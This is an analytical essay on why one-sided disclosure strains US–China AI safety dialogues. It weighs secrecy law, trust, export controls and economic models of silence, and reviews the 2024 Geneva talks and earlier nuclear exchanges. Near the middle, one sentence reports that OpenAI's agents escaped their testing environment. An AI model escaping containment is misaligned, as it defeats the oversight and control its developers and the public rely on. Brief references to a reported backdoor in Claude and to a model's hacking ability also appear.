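In military talks, Chinese officials have defended secrecy by arguing that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the inferior force and that greater transparency could give the United States insights that would weaken it further, according to *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations*, a briefing for the US Congress (Campbell, 2021). They have resisted agreements on matters from arms control to rules of engagement because such agreements might limit China's options or endanger its position. On nuclear weapons, they say that Washington and Moscow should take the first steps, since both have much larger arsenals.

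This argument depends on the same disclosure harming one side more than the other. If two rival countries each reveal which of their radar stations are out of order, the stronger one can cover the gaps with aircraft and spare stations, while the weaker one has shown its rival where to attack. Uncertainty also protects the weaker country, because a rival that doesn't know how many missiles the country has must allow for more than it can see.

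The same logic could give China a reason to withhold details of its AI chip stocks. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has access to only one-seventh as much computing power as the United States. An honest account of China's chip stocks would help Washington see how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

Some Americans have said they want talks partly for this kind of insight. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that dialogue lets the United States see China's successes and failures in AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chu no longer speaks for the government, but a Chinese official who read her remarks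 would have good reason to be careful.

Observers disagree about how the gap affects Beijing's willingness to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Kimmel, a former US diplomat, sees the gap as an obstacle in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He writes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and he considers this the closest parallel to AI. An adviser to the Chinese government gave his view some support in September, saying that China might no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies because its laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April.

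Being behind in AI gives China a reason to hide its chip stocks and military systems, but it doesn't explain why Chinese companies publish the weights of their best-known models and say much less about safety tests. Whether or not China is behind, a company might hide its tests because the results are embarrassing, because it ran very few, or because a foreign government could use them against it.

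Inexperience can also look like secrecy. At a Carnegie Endowment event in 2011, the nuclear expert Li Bin discussed why the Second Artillery, the PLA branch that then operated China's land-based missiles, was reluctant to hold the direct talks that American officials wanted. He thought its officers lacked confidence because their training was mostly military rather than scientific and they had little experience discussing nuclear policy with foreigners. He expected that practice in Track 1.5 meetings would help, but that foreign pressure would not work. Ministries that handle AI may have a similar problem, since an official who cannot answer a technical question may give the same vague reply as one who refuses to.

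### Intentions and capabilities

Chinese participants have sometimes believed that their side was more open. At the same Carnegie Endowment event, Li and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, discussed why nuclear talks had stalled. American officials wanted more transparency, while the Chinese believed they had already been more transparent than the Americans.

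The two sides disagreed about what counted as openness. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has not. Chinese experts believed that, with this pledge, China had disclosed the most important fact about its arsenal, which is what it would use the weapons for. American analysts discounted the pledge and wanted to know about the weapons themselves. According to Kulacki, Chinese participants resented this suspicion and attributed it to arrogance.

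Both views are reasonable. A government can abandon a promise much faster than it can build missiles, so an American planner would rather know about the missiles. A Chinese planner with a small arsenal sees danger in sharing that information, because an enemy that knows where the weapons are might destroy them in a first strike. Kulacki also had evidence that the pledge was more than propaganda. A classified Chinese textbook on missile operations described a small force, kept off alert, for use only in retaliation, though it could not show what a later government would do.

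The pattern has reappeared in AI talks. The former US official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that Chinese participants wanted to begin with broad principles, while the Americans wanted to discuss how militaries would apply them. The Americans presented an exercise in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe the algorithm was to blame. The country responsible would need to show how carefully it had tested the weapon, not just state that its intentions were peaceful.

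The former official thought this exercise had persuaded the Chinese team to discuss details. He is an American judging his own side's success, but the exercise does show why it is hard to rely on a principle such as human control without some information about testing. To a Chinese participant, though, an American who asks for those details may seem to be ignoring a commitment China has already made.

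### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao (2026) argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that the two countries also have different ideas about trust. In her account, trust between states depends on institutions and power as well as feelings. She writes that the United States increasingly sees China's AI development as a systemic challenge, and that many in China believe American concern about security hides a plan to contain their country. AI makes this suspicion worse because it is complex, opaque and quick to change, so each side struggles to verify the other's intentions. When someone proposes cooperation, both governments first ask whether it would help the other side.

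Her central argument is that people in Western security practice often expect rules, mechanisms and transparency to build trust gradually, while people in China's diplomatic and security culture more commonly see trust as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct." From the Chinese perspective, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a country that China deeply distrusts often seems to carry more risk than benefit.

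If Xiao is right, two honest delegations could reach a deadlock. The Americans would ask for test results to start building trust, and the Chinese would wait for evidence of goodwill before sharing them. The Americans would then suspect the Chinese of hiding something, and the Chinese would suspect the Americans of coming to collect information.

Xiao still thinks some cooperation is possible. She calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic under current conditions, but says the technology is changing the traditional Chinese logic. A system that escapes control can cause harm across borders, whatever the two governments think of each other. She therefore recommends limited technical cooperation, including sharing information about accidents, to reduce the chance of miscalculation.

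Her thesis is an experienced participant's generalization, and she does not support it with a survey or a comparison of past negotiations. Some of what she and others have written since fits it poorly. In *Beyond the AI Race* in May, Xiao recommended building trust step by step through practical cooperation, the sequence she had described as Western. By September she was arguing that the two countries could work on AI safety despite their distrust, although she added that official talks would probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence."

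In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same Tsinghua center, said that an alert system for AI incidents would not require the two countries to establish strategic trust first, only to acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities. David Edelman told Brookings that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has lasted seven years because of "mutual interest," without mutual trust between the governments.

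Some Americans, meanwhile, want trust to come first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends postponing red lines and release restrictions until confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust." According to the paper, smaller technical exchanges would help create that trust, so its plan combines the two approaches that Xiao contrasts. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that he would be very wary of an AI channel.

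These examples weaken the idea of a sharp cultural divide, but they don't show that officials in the two countries think alike. Xiao and Sun are academics recommending a policy, and they may be arguing against their own government's habits. Comparing China's behavior toward different partners would reveal more. If trust is decisive, Chinese agencies should tell friendly governments more about AI accidents than they tell Washington, even when the information is equally sensitive. If they are equally secretive with both, law or bureaucratic habit is a better explanation.

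The thesis would also be doubtful if China, while still distrusting the United States, repeatedly gave it sensitive information in return for something valuable. If American negotiators also refused to share sensitive information until they trusted their counterparts, Xiao would be describing how wary rivals behave in general, and the cultural contrast would explain little.

### The Chinese countercharge

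Chinese officials and experts complain in turn that the United States asks China to be open while restricting its access to technology, meetings and decisions. One grievance is the American export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese delegation in Geneva objected firmly to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*.

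Lucero explains that this was more than a diversion from the agenda, because many Chinese specialists considered the risks the Americans wanted to discuss rather abstract or distant, while export controls were already harming Chinese companies. Some saw the American approach as disingenuous, or as a way to keep China in second place. Cai Cuihong's Fudan University commentary describes how the restrictions have widened. The first Trump administration treated AI as one of several strategic technologies, the Biden administration aimed chip controls directly at frontier AI, and the second Trump administration extended the competition to the whole AI ecosystem. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that more openness would end restrictions that have grown under both American parties.

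Beijing also fears that Washington will use safety as a reason for restrictions. In a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke linked this fear to the blacklists and export controls that Washington has already justified on national security grounds. She noted that Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called for AI to remain under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept."

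An essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strengthened the suspicion in September. He called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development and wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy to delay China's progress. Experts interviewed for People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) stressed the value of cooperation, but the article accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers.

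This gives a Chinese laboratory a practical reason to keep quiet. If it admits that one of its models helped a tester plan a cyberattack, someone in Washington may use the admission to argue for a ban. Xiao notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3. American laboratories have the same problem. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

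American officials would answer that their restrictions respond to real misconduct. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. Singer opposes any deal in which Washington would relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Export controls could therefore still give Chinese participants a reason to hold back even if the safety talks went well.

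A second grievance is about who writes the rules. Xiao complained in March that some countries were using alliances to settle AI rules and leaving out many others, including China. The international network of government AI safety institutes, for example, started work in 2024 without a Chinese member. Chinese experts who have no say in how such a group designs its tests may not want to give it results.

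Visa barriers are harder to assess. A 2020 US proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that Washington associates with China's military. Xiao wrote in September that opportunities for direct contact had become increasingly limited. She wanted researchers to be able to join a technical discussion without worrying that it would make later travel or academic exchanges harder. But American visas can't explain every absence by Chinese researchers, because China's own exit rules now create some of the same difficulty.

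The Chinese grievance that most directly mirrors the American complaint is that American companies keep their models closed. Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed people in both countries. Anthropic's caution was understandable, but the refusal left the Chinese experts to rely on an American company's description of a model that might be used against their country.

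Cai brought several of these complaints together in May 2026. Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*, proposed three principles for cooperation:

- Reciprocity: information should flow both ways. One side should not write the standards while the other submits to inspection.
- Boundaries: cooperation should deal with serious risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither side should use AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent.
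- Openness: countries beyond the leading AI powers should take part in governance, including through the United Nations. Cai is using the word to mean wide participation, so this principle does not commit China to disclose more.

Under her first principle, China could accept common formats for evaluations and shared terms for risks. It would not treat one country's test results as proof of compliance with international standards, or allow a safety evaluation to become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights, training data or core engineering details.

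Cai's objection to one-sided assessment is reasonable, because the country that designs a test decides what counts as a failure. But her limits would also protect a company that had something to hide. She does not say whether China would accept an audit of training data if American laboratories accepted the same one. The answer would help show whether China objects mainly to unequal terms or to inspection of any kind. This question matters less for model weights, which Chinese companies often publish.

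### American limits

The Americans have much to conceal as well. Their most sensitive information belongs to private companies, which compete with one another and with China. Singer wants the government to work closely with these companies before any official talks, so that its delegates don't accidentally reveal intellectual property or national security information. He also thinks neither country should explain how its testers try to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialized biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

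Openness about safety can make AI less safe. A tester who explains how a safeguard failed may also be explaining how to defeat it. Guest and colleagues worry that conversations about safety could also spread ideas for building more powerful systems, which could speed up development and put dangerous knowledge in more hands. The risk could also make laboratories unwilling to let their employees attend. The researchers suggest that organizers agree on rules against sharing technical specifics. Such rules would reduce the danger but leave participants with less to exchange.

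American export law can apply to conversations as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American who tells a Chinese citizen about controlled technology may need a license, even if they are talking in a third country. The rules generally exempt published information, so a cautious company lawyer will advise employees to discuss only public papers and system cards. A Chinese delegation that has already read these will learn little.

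Congress has put further limits on contact with the PLA. A 1999 law bars the secretary of defense from authorizing military contact that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. According to Campbell, these include nuclear operations, surveillance, space operations and other advanced capabilities. The law does not cover conversations between university scientists, but it would restrict what American officers could say in official talks about military AI.

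Many Americans also fear that they would be helping a rival. Blumenthal thought an AI channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property, and some American officials claim China sends spies to Track 2 meetings. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Xiao argued in May that this idea of a race makes both countries less transparent, because people start to see any exchange of information as a concession. Taking part in a dialogue can also damage Americans' careers. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of improper contact with an adversary, or officials may see an unofficial dialogue as an unauthorized attempt to influence foreign policy.

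Even an American who is willing to share information may have little to share. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to make decisions. An American professor who can't answer a question about OpenAI's unreleased models probably doesn't know the answer. American officials may know more, but Lucero explains that there are constitutional and practical limits on how far the government can regulate private AI. Officials may therefore be unable to promise that a laboratory will disclose anything. A Chinese official who is used to a more powerful state might mistake this explanation for an excuse.

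Chinese participants also have some reason to doubt the Americans' independence. Before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials, and it intended to discuss the results with officials afterward. The former official told DefenseScoop that good Track 2 dialogues need this kind of connection, and hoped the Chinese participants were doing the same.

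### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all produce the same silence in a meeting room, but they predict different behavior elsewhere:

| Possible reason for silence | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Chinese secrecy law | Speakers disclose more once an agency has cleared the material, whichever country they are talking to. |
| Prepared positions | Delegations answer written questions sent weeks ahead much more fully than questions in the room. |
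| Personal risk | The same people say more in private conversations, or after they retire, than in front of colleagues. |
| Relative weakness | China discloses more in areas where it has caught up and stays quiet where it is behind. |
| Trust as a precondition | Disclosure increases after relations improve, although the law and the technical gap stay the same. |
| Resentment of American terms | China provides information under jointly written rules that it refused to provide under American ones. |
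| American company secrecy | American laboratories are as guarded with other American companies as with Chinese experts. |
| American fear of helping a rival | American laboratories tell allied governments about safety problems that they hide from China. |

Events in 2026 roughly test two of these reasons. Chinese laboratories narrowed the technical gap from April onward, but distrust over AI grew, especially after the American accusations of September 8. China still agreed to an official dialogue and an incident channel later that month, which fits the argument about weakness better than the argument that trust must come first. This is thin evidence, though, because agreeing to talk is not the same as disclosing anything. Fear of AI itself was also growing after OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment, and that could have made Beijing more willing to talk regardless of the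 gap.

Following the same people from one setting to another would be more informative. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting experts from third countries so that participants are less likely to see a dialogue as a contest between the United States and China. If a Chinese scientist describes a failed safety test at such a meeting but avoids the subject when the only foreigners present are American, secrecy law cannot be the whole reason, because it applies equally in both settings. Organizers could make the same comparison for American speakers by keeping a private record of how often, in each setting, they say something their companies have not published.

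## How does unequal openness turn into suspicion and withdrawal?

During a meeting, participants rarely have that kind of evidence. When they get a vague answer or none, they have to decide what it means. If they assume the worst, an unequal exchange can damage a dialogue even when neither side is hiding anything serious. Economists have studied how to interpret silence since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and company managers in mind. Their results also help explain when a quiet delegation deserves suspicion.

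### What silence tells a listener

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality" and Paul Milgrom's "Good News and Bad News" showed that silence can reveal as much as an admission. Suppose several laboratories have tested their safeguards and each wants outsiders to think well of it. The laboratory with the best score publishes it. Outsiders then assume that every silent laboratory did worse, so the second-best publishes too, and so on down the list. Eventually only the laboratory with the worst score has no reason to publish, and outsiders can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this "unraveling."

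The result holds only if outsiders know that the speaker has the information, the speaker can prove it without losing anything by doing so, and nobody can lie. Private talks about AI rarely meet these conditions. A scientist who says in a closed meeting that the tests went well usually can't show the full results, so even a laboratory with good news may struggle to convince anyone.

Ronald Dye dropped the first assumption in "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985). If listeners cannot tell whether a speaker has anything to disclose, speakers with bad news can hide among those with no news. Suppose that half of the laboratories never ran the test, that outsiders don't know which half, and that every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The unraveling then stops partway, and only laboratories that scored above about 41 publish. The silent group contains untested laboratories, whose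 safeguards would score 50 on average, and tested ones that average about 21. Outsiders therefore expect about 41 from any silent laboratory. A laboratory that scored 30 benefits from this estimate, while one that never ran the test looks worse than it probably is.

Speakers who may not talk create the same confusion. A scientist who follows secrecy rules, or a diplomat who reads from a script, will stay silent about good and bad results alike. Suppose an American engineer believes there is a 30% chance that her Chinese counterpart's laboratory is hiding a serious safety problem. She asks about it, and he changes the subject. How worried she should now be depends on how free he was to answer, as these invented figures show:

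| Who stayed silent | How often he is silent if there is a problem | How often he is silent if there is none | Chance of a problem after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free speaker | 90% | 20% | About 66% |
| An instructed speaker | 95% | 90% | About 31% |
| One or the other, with equal probability | 92.5% | 55% | About 42% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 free speakers, 270 of the 300 with a problem stay silent, and so do 140 of the 700 without one. So 270 of the 410 silent speakers, or 66%, have a problem. Among 1,000 instructed speakers, 285 with a problem and 630 without one stay silent, so only 31% of the silent speakers have a problem. That is close to the 30% of all speakers who have one, so the engineer learns almost nothing from the instructed speakers' silence, even though they are silent far more often.

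If she mistakes an instructed speaker for a free one, her error will be serious and will grow with each meeting. If she treats a second silence as fresh evidence, her estimate rises from 66% to about 90%, when the correct figure for an instructed speaker would be about 32%. Even with a free speaker, she should be careful about counting each silence as new evidence, because a person who avoided a question in March may avoid it in June for the same reason.

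Chinese participants can make the same mistake about Americans, and perhaps more easily. If they think of the United States as an open society, they may expect an American engineer to speak freely and take her silence as a sign of trouble, when she is only following a company lawyer's advice.

A speaker can reduce the misunderstanding by saying which subjects are off limits, but this helps only if they do so before anyone asks about them. Once an awkward question comes up, a person with something to hide could also claim to be under instructions. However, a detailed list might reveal where the sensitive information is.

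People do not necessarily judge silence as harshly as the theory suggests. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?" (2021) with a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent. The other had to guess the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. Players often concealed low numbers, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. But these players had no history of rivalry. American and Chinese officials arrive with strong views about each other, so they may well be too suspicious of it.

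An answer can also sound evasive because the two sides use words differently. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the Americans in his Track 2 dialogue took some time to realize that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. Until both sides wrote their definitions down, they were "talking past each other." An American who asked about a "system" might have received an answer about a "platform" and concluded that the speaker was dodging.

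### American suspicions of misdirection

Some Americans suspect Beijing of using talks to create a false impression, gain time, or draw attention away from what it is doing. According to Kimmel, the more hawkish among them believe that China has reason to concede very little in direct talks, and that long negotiations postpone changes it doesn't want. They also believe that talks help Beijing present itself as a "responsible power" and give an otherwise difficult summit another result to list.

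The hawks also doubt that China would keep an agreement, or mean the same thing by it. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he may have meant keeping users safe, or protecting Chinese technology and national security from foreigners. In 2015, the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since it depended on a government's "intent" and neither side trusted the other to judge that.

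Delay harms the United States only if Washington puts off something useful while it waits, and there is little sign of that so far. Martina and Hunnicutt, in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, quoted an American official who said before the 2024 talks that US policies on protecting technology were "not up for negotiation." In September 2026, US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models, although the two presidents had agreed in May to resume official AI talks. The suspicion about delay would be more convincing if Washington began to postpone export controls or safety rules to keep the talks alive.

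Both the American and Chinese governments want to look responsible. Kimmel says that either may have reasons to talk and do nothing, and Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate that both recognize that it matters for the rest of the world to see them talking. Wanting this reputation may also make it harder for a government to abandon its promises, but only if they are specific enough for others to notice when it breaks them.

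Some Americans think information gathering can work in their favor. The former official quoted by DefenseScoop, who did not mind Chinese note-takers, said that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver the Americans' message faster. Former US officials quoted by Chow thought that a new round of talks would help American security even if it were only dialogue for its own sake, partly because Washington would learn about China's progress. Both arguments assume that the Americans control what they give away. A delegation gives away little by presenting a prepared account of its testing methods, but an engineer who improvises an answer about a failed safeguard could give away much more.

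Kimmel accepts many of the hawks' points but still thinks the two countries should cooperate against risks that threaten both, such as terrorists who use AI to make weapons. This is a good reason to hold talks on those subjects, though it doesn't show that Beijing will be open in them.

### Chinese suspicions of containment

Many in China suspect a different kind of misdirection, in which Americans talk about safety to slow China down. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap." The fear is reasonable from a Chinese point of view, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped improving their models now.

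Some American proposals make this suspicion more plausible. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in a Brookings article by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, wants safety agreements to place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible. Kimmel mentions Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise.

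MacCarthy and Schonander expect a similar reaction if Washington uses safety talks to press China to restrict open-source models. They write that almost all of China's models are open source and that Chinese companies rely on this to spread their technology at home and abroad. A limit that formally applied equally to both countries would therefore hurt China more.

Chinese experts also doubted how seriously the United States took safety at home. The Chinese analyst behind Geopolitechs, who had attended several expert discussions, wrote in 2024 that some Chinese participants thought their country was already ahead in regulation. Chinese companies were legally required to watermark AI-generated material, use lawful training data and evaluate safety, while American companies mostly made voluntary promises. American experts doubted that China took the most extreme risks seriously. They asked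 whether China would apply the same standards to those risks as the United States, and the analyst thought American companies feared falling behind if it did not. Since then, American states have passed safety laws and Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for dangerous abilities, so both doubts are weaker now.

The best evidence against the pretext theory is that American developers have accepted limits on their own business that do nothing to contain China. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public, including American customers. A company that cared only about holding China back could have sold the model at home.

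But Chinese skeptics then gained new evidence. Anthropic shared Mythos with a group that grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. In June the US government ordered limits on foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards, but later lifted those on Fable. An American official can sincerely fear AI and also want to keep China behind, so evidence that the fear is real does not rule out the other motive. Washington would do more to ease suspicion if it accepted limits on American laboratories as burdensome as those it proposed for Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the United States take the smaller step of keeping export controls out of the safety talks and not using the talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

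### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Both suspicions affected the first official AI talks, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. After Biden and Xi endorsed the idea in November 2023, the two sides discussed the agenda several times, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in April.

The two governments' announcements described the talks differently. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), an American official told reporters that the talks would focus on "risk and safety," especially in advanced systems, and would not seek particular deliverables. The Americans ruled out any technical collaboration, but planned to complain that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

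The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern," according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last phrase left room for export controls, which the Americans had said they would not negotiate.

Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Geopolitechs points out that the Chinese ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance. The choice of Yang over someone from that department fits Lucero's view that Beijing's main concern was its relationship with Washington.

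*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (The Japan Times, 2024) describes a seven-hour meeting between American and Chinese delegations of about nine officials each. Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The American team arrived with high hopes, but four people who attended said that these soon collapsed. They said the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

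MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as focused on military AI, but this seems too narrow. Both governments described a wider discussion in their statements, and neither listed its defense ministry among the participants.

Afterward, each side published its own account. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the two sides had compared their approaches to safety. It also said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It gave no details, but Geopolitechs said these concerns were probably about surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The American statement ended by stressing the need to keep lines of communication open.

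CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported the Chinese account, which called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive," said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, and recorded China's "solemn position" on American restrictions. Both statements say the two sides described how they deal with AI risks, but neither says what anyone learned.

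*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* noted that the governments issued no joint statement and that neither indicated whether or when they would meet again. Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue," but considered it a success that the two governments could discuss AI calmly. It expected a second round, but none took place in the next two years.

Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings who previously worked in the White House, was much harsher. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared." As a result, he said, the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. Hass had left government years before the meeting, so he did not witness it. His account also needs some qualification, because the two sides did discuss the agenda beforehand.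 They may have prepared without resolving their disagreement, or each may have assumed the other would give way once the talks began.

### Was secrecy the problem?

Mismatched agendas explain the failure in Geneva better than secrecy does. The announcements differed before anyone had a chance to withhold information, and the complaints afterward were about what the other side wanted to discuss. Neither government publicly accused the other of refusing to answer questions about its models or tests. Singer, an American observer, and the Chinese analyst at Geopolitechs both describe a mismatch between the two delegations.

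Secrecy may still have contributed. Center's complaint about scripted Chinese diplomacy suggests that some delegates could not have answered detailed questions even under a shared agenda. The Chinese delegates may also have brought up export controls to avoid talking about safety tests. This would be more likely if they still refused questions about the tests after the Americans had discussed export controls at length, but the public accounts are not detailed enough to show whether they did.

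The earlier arithmetic is another reason for caution. Yang's department manages relations with a region and does not test models, so if he said nothing about a Chinese laboratory's safety failures, the Americans should have inferred very little from his silence. A technical official's silence might have meant more, but only if that official was free to speak.

If agendas were the main problem, negotiators can avoid another failure by agreeing on the subjects in advance and sending people who can discuss them, but this preparation would not change the result if the Chinese participants were determined to reveal nothing. Hass recommends settling the agenda and expectations first, which is worth doing in either case because it would make a later refusal easier to recognize.

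### From disappointment to withdrawal

A disappointing exchange could start a cycle. One side's participants go home feeling they told more than they learned, and their superiors decide the talks are not worth a senior official's time. The next delegation is more junior and has less authority to share anything. The other side notices and becomes more guarded, which confirms the first side's suspicions. Eventually, funders stop paying for the dialogue. This sequence is plausible, but public evidence from AI talks supports only parts of it.

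The disappointment is documented, at least for the Americans in Geneva, and so is the skepticism that followed. Singer wrote in 2026 that former US officials were among those who doubted the value of official AI talks, and the former officials Kimmel polled were less hopeful about nearly every topic than people from unofficial dialogues. But these officials had years of experience with other failed US–China talks, so Geneva may only have confirmed doubts they already had.

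There is no good evidence that disappointment led to junior delegations. The Americans in Geneva were already "mid-tier officials" before anything had gone wrong, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). Official contacts resumed at a higher level in 2026, with Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussing AI in September. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor in July that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. They worried that such a senior politician would make the first meeting too political, whereas the cycle predicts delegations that are too junior.

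It is harder to tell whether participants became more guarded, because nobody has published a comparison of what they said before and after a bad meeting. One incident shows how it could happen. The former official told DefenseScoop that during a Track 2 discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official said weapons needed a "75% safety level." The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, and he asked whether the result would be "one dead American." The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but the exchange was tense.

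The remark at least gave the Americans a figure to argue with. The former official then repeated it to a reporter without naming the speaker. A Chinese participant who read the article might decide to avoid jokes and numbers at the next meeting. The Americans could then mistake his caution for secrecy, although one of them had helped cause it.

The two-year gap in official talks could be a withdrawal caused by disappointment, but it could also have other causes. The Geneva meeting was six months before a US presidential election, and the new administration showed little interest in resuming the talks. According to Geopolitechs, the two governments' negotiations on AI concentrated instead on chip exports and computing power. Some cooperation also continued after the bad meeting, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

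Other US–China dialogues have stopped for reasons unrelated to what anyone disclosed. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. An AI dialogue could end the same way even if both sides shared information equally.

Public evidence also doesn't show that any AI dialogue lost its funding because one side shared too little. The suspension of a US–China nuclear dialogue in 2019 is the closer precedent. Unofficial AI talks multiplied while the official ones were on hold, and Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. They may have benefited from the lack of official talks, since governments and foundations had few other ways to keep in touch. Their organizers may also be more patient. Hass said that some rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue seemed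 to achieve nothing and were followed by sudden progress. A sponsor who judged the dialogue by one of those rounds could have stopped funding it just before it made progress.

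## What did earlier US–China exchanges show about one side telling more?

The AI dialogues are too recent and too private to show the long-term effects of unequal openness. An older series of talks about nuclear weapons provides better evidence. American and Chinese experts met regularly from 2004 to 2019, and several participants later published assessments of what each side had learned. The Americans disclosed more than the Chinese did, and Washington eventually stopped funding the talks. But the organizers thought both countries had benefited, and unequal disclosure was only one of several reasons the talks ended.

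### Fifteen years of nuclear talks

In the early 2000s the two governments had almost no official contact about nuclear weapons, and the United States knew little about Chinese nuclear strategy. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted each military to "demystify" itself to the other. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed to fund a Track 1.5 dialogue for this purpose.

*Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020), a volume of essays by American and Chinese participants, counts 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The agency spent about $5 million on them, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, did much of the organizing on the American side. According to *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll 2020), its Chinese partners were two think tanks, one affiliated with the PLA and the other with the foreign ministry.

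The Beijing meetings were large and formal, and grew from 29 participants in 2004 to more than 80. The Hawaii meetings were more relaxed. Michael Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had helped organize the early rounds, thought that the somewhat less senior participants in Hawaii talked more openly (*Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, 2014).

The Americans wanted to learn what worried China and to prepare the ground for official talks. However, Roberts says the effort began without clearly defined objectives. This makes it harder to judge whether the United States got enough in return.

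### How the Chinese participants opened up

At the first meetings, Chinese participants stuck to prepared talking points, especially when Taiwan came up. In later years, each side routinely stated its position on Taiwan and then moved on.

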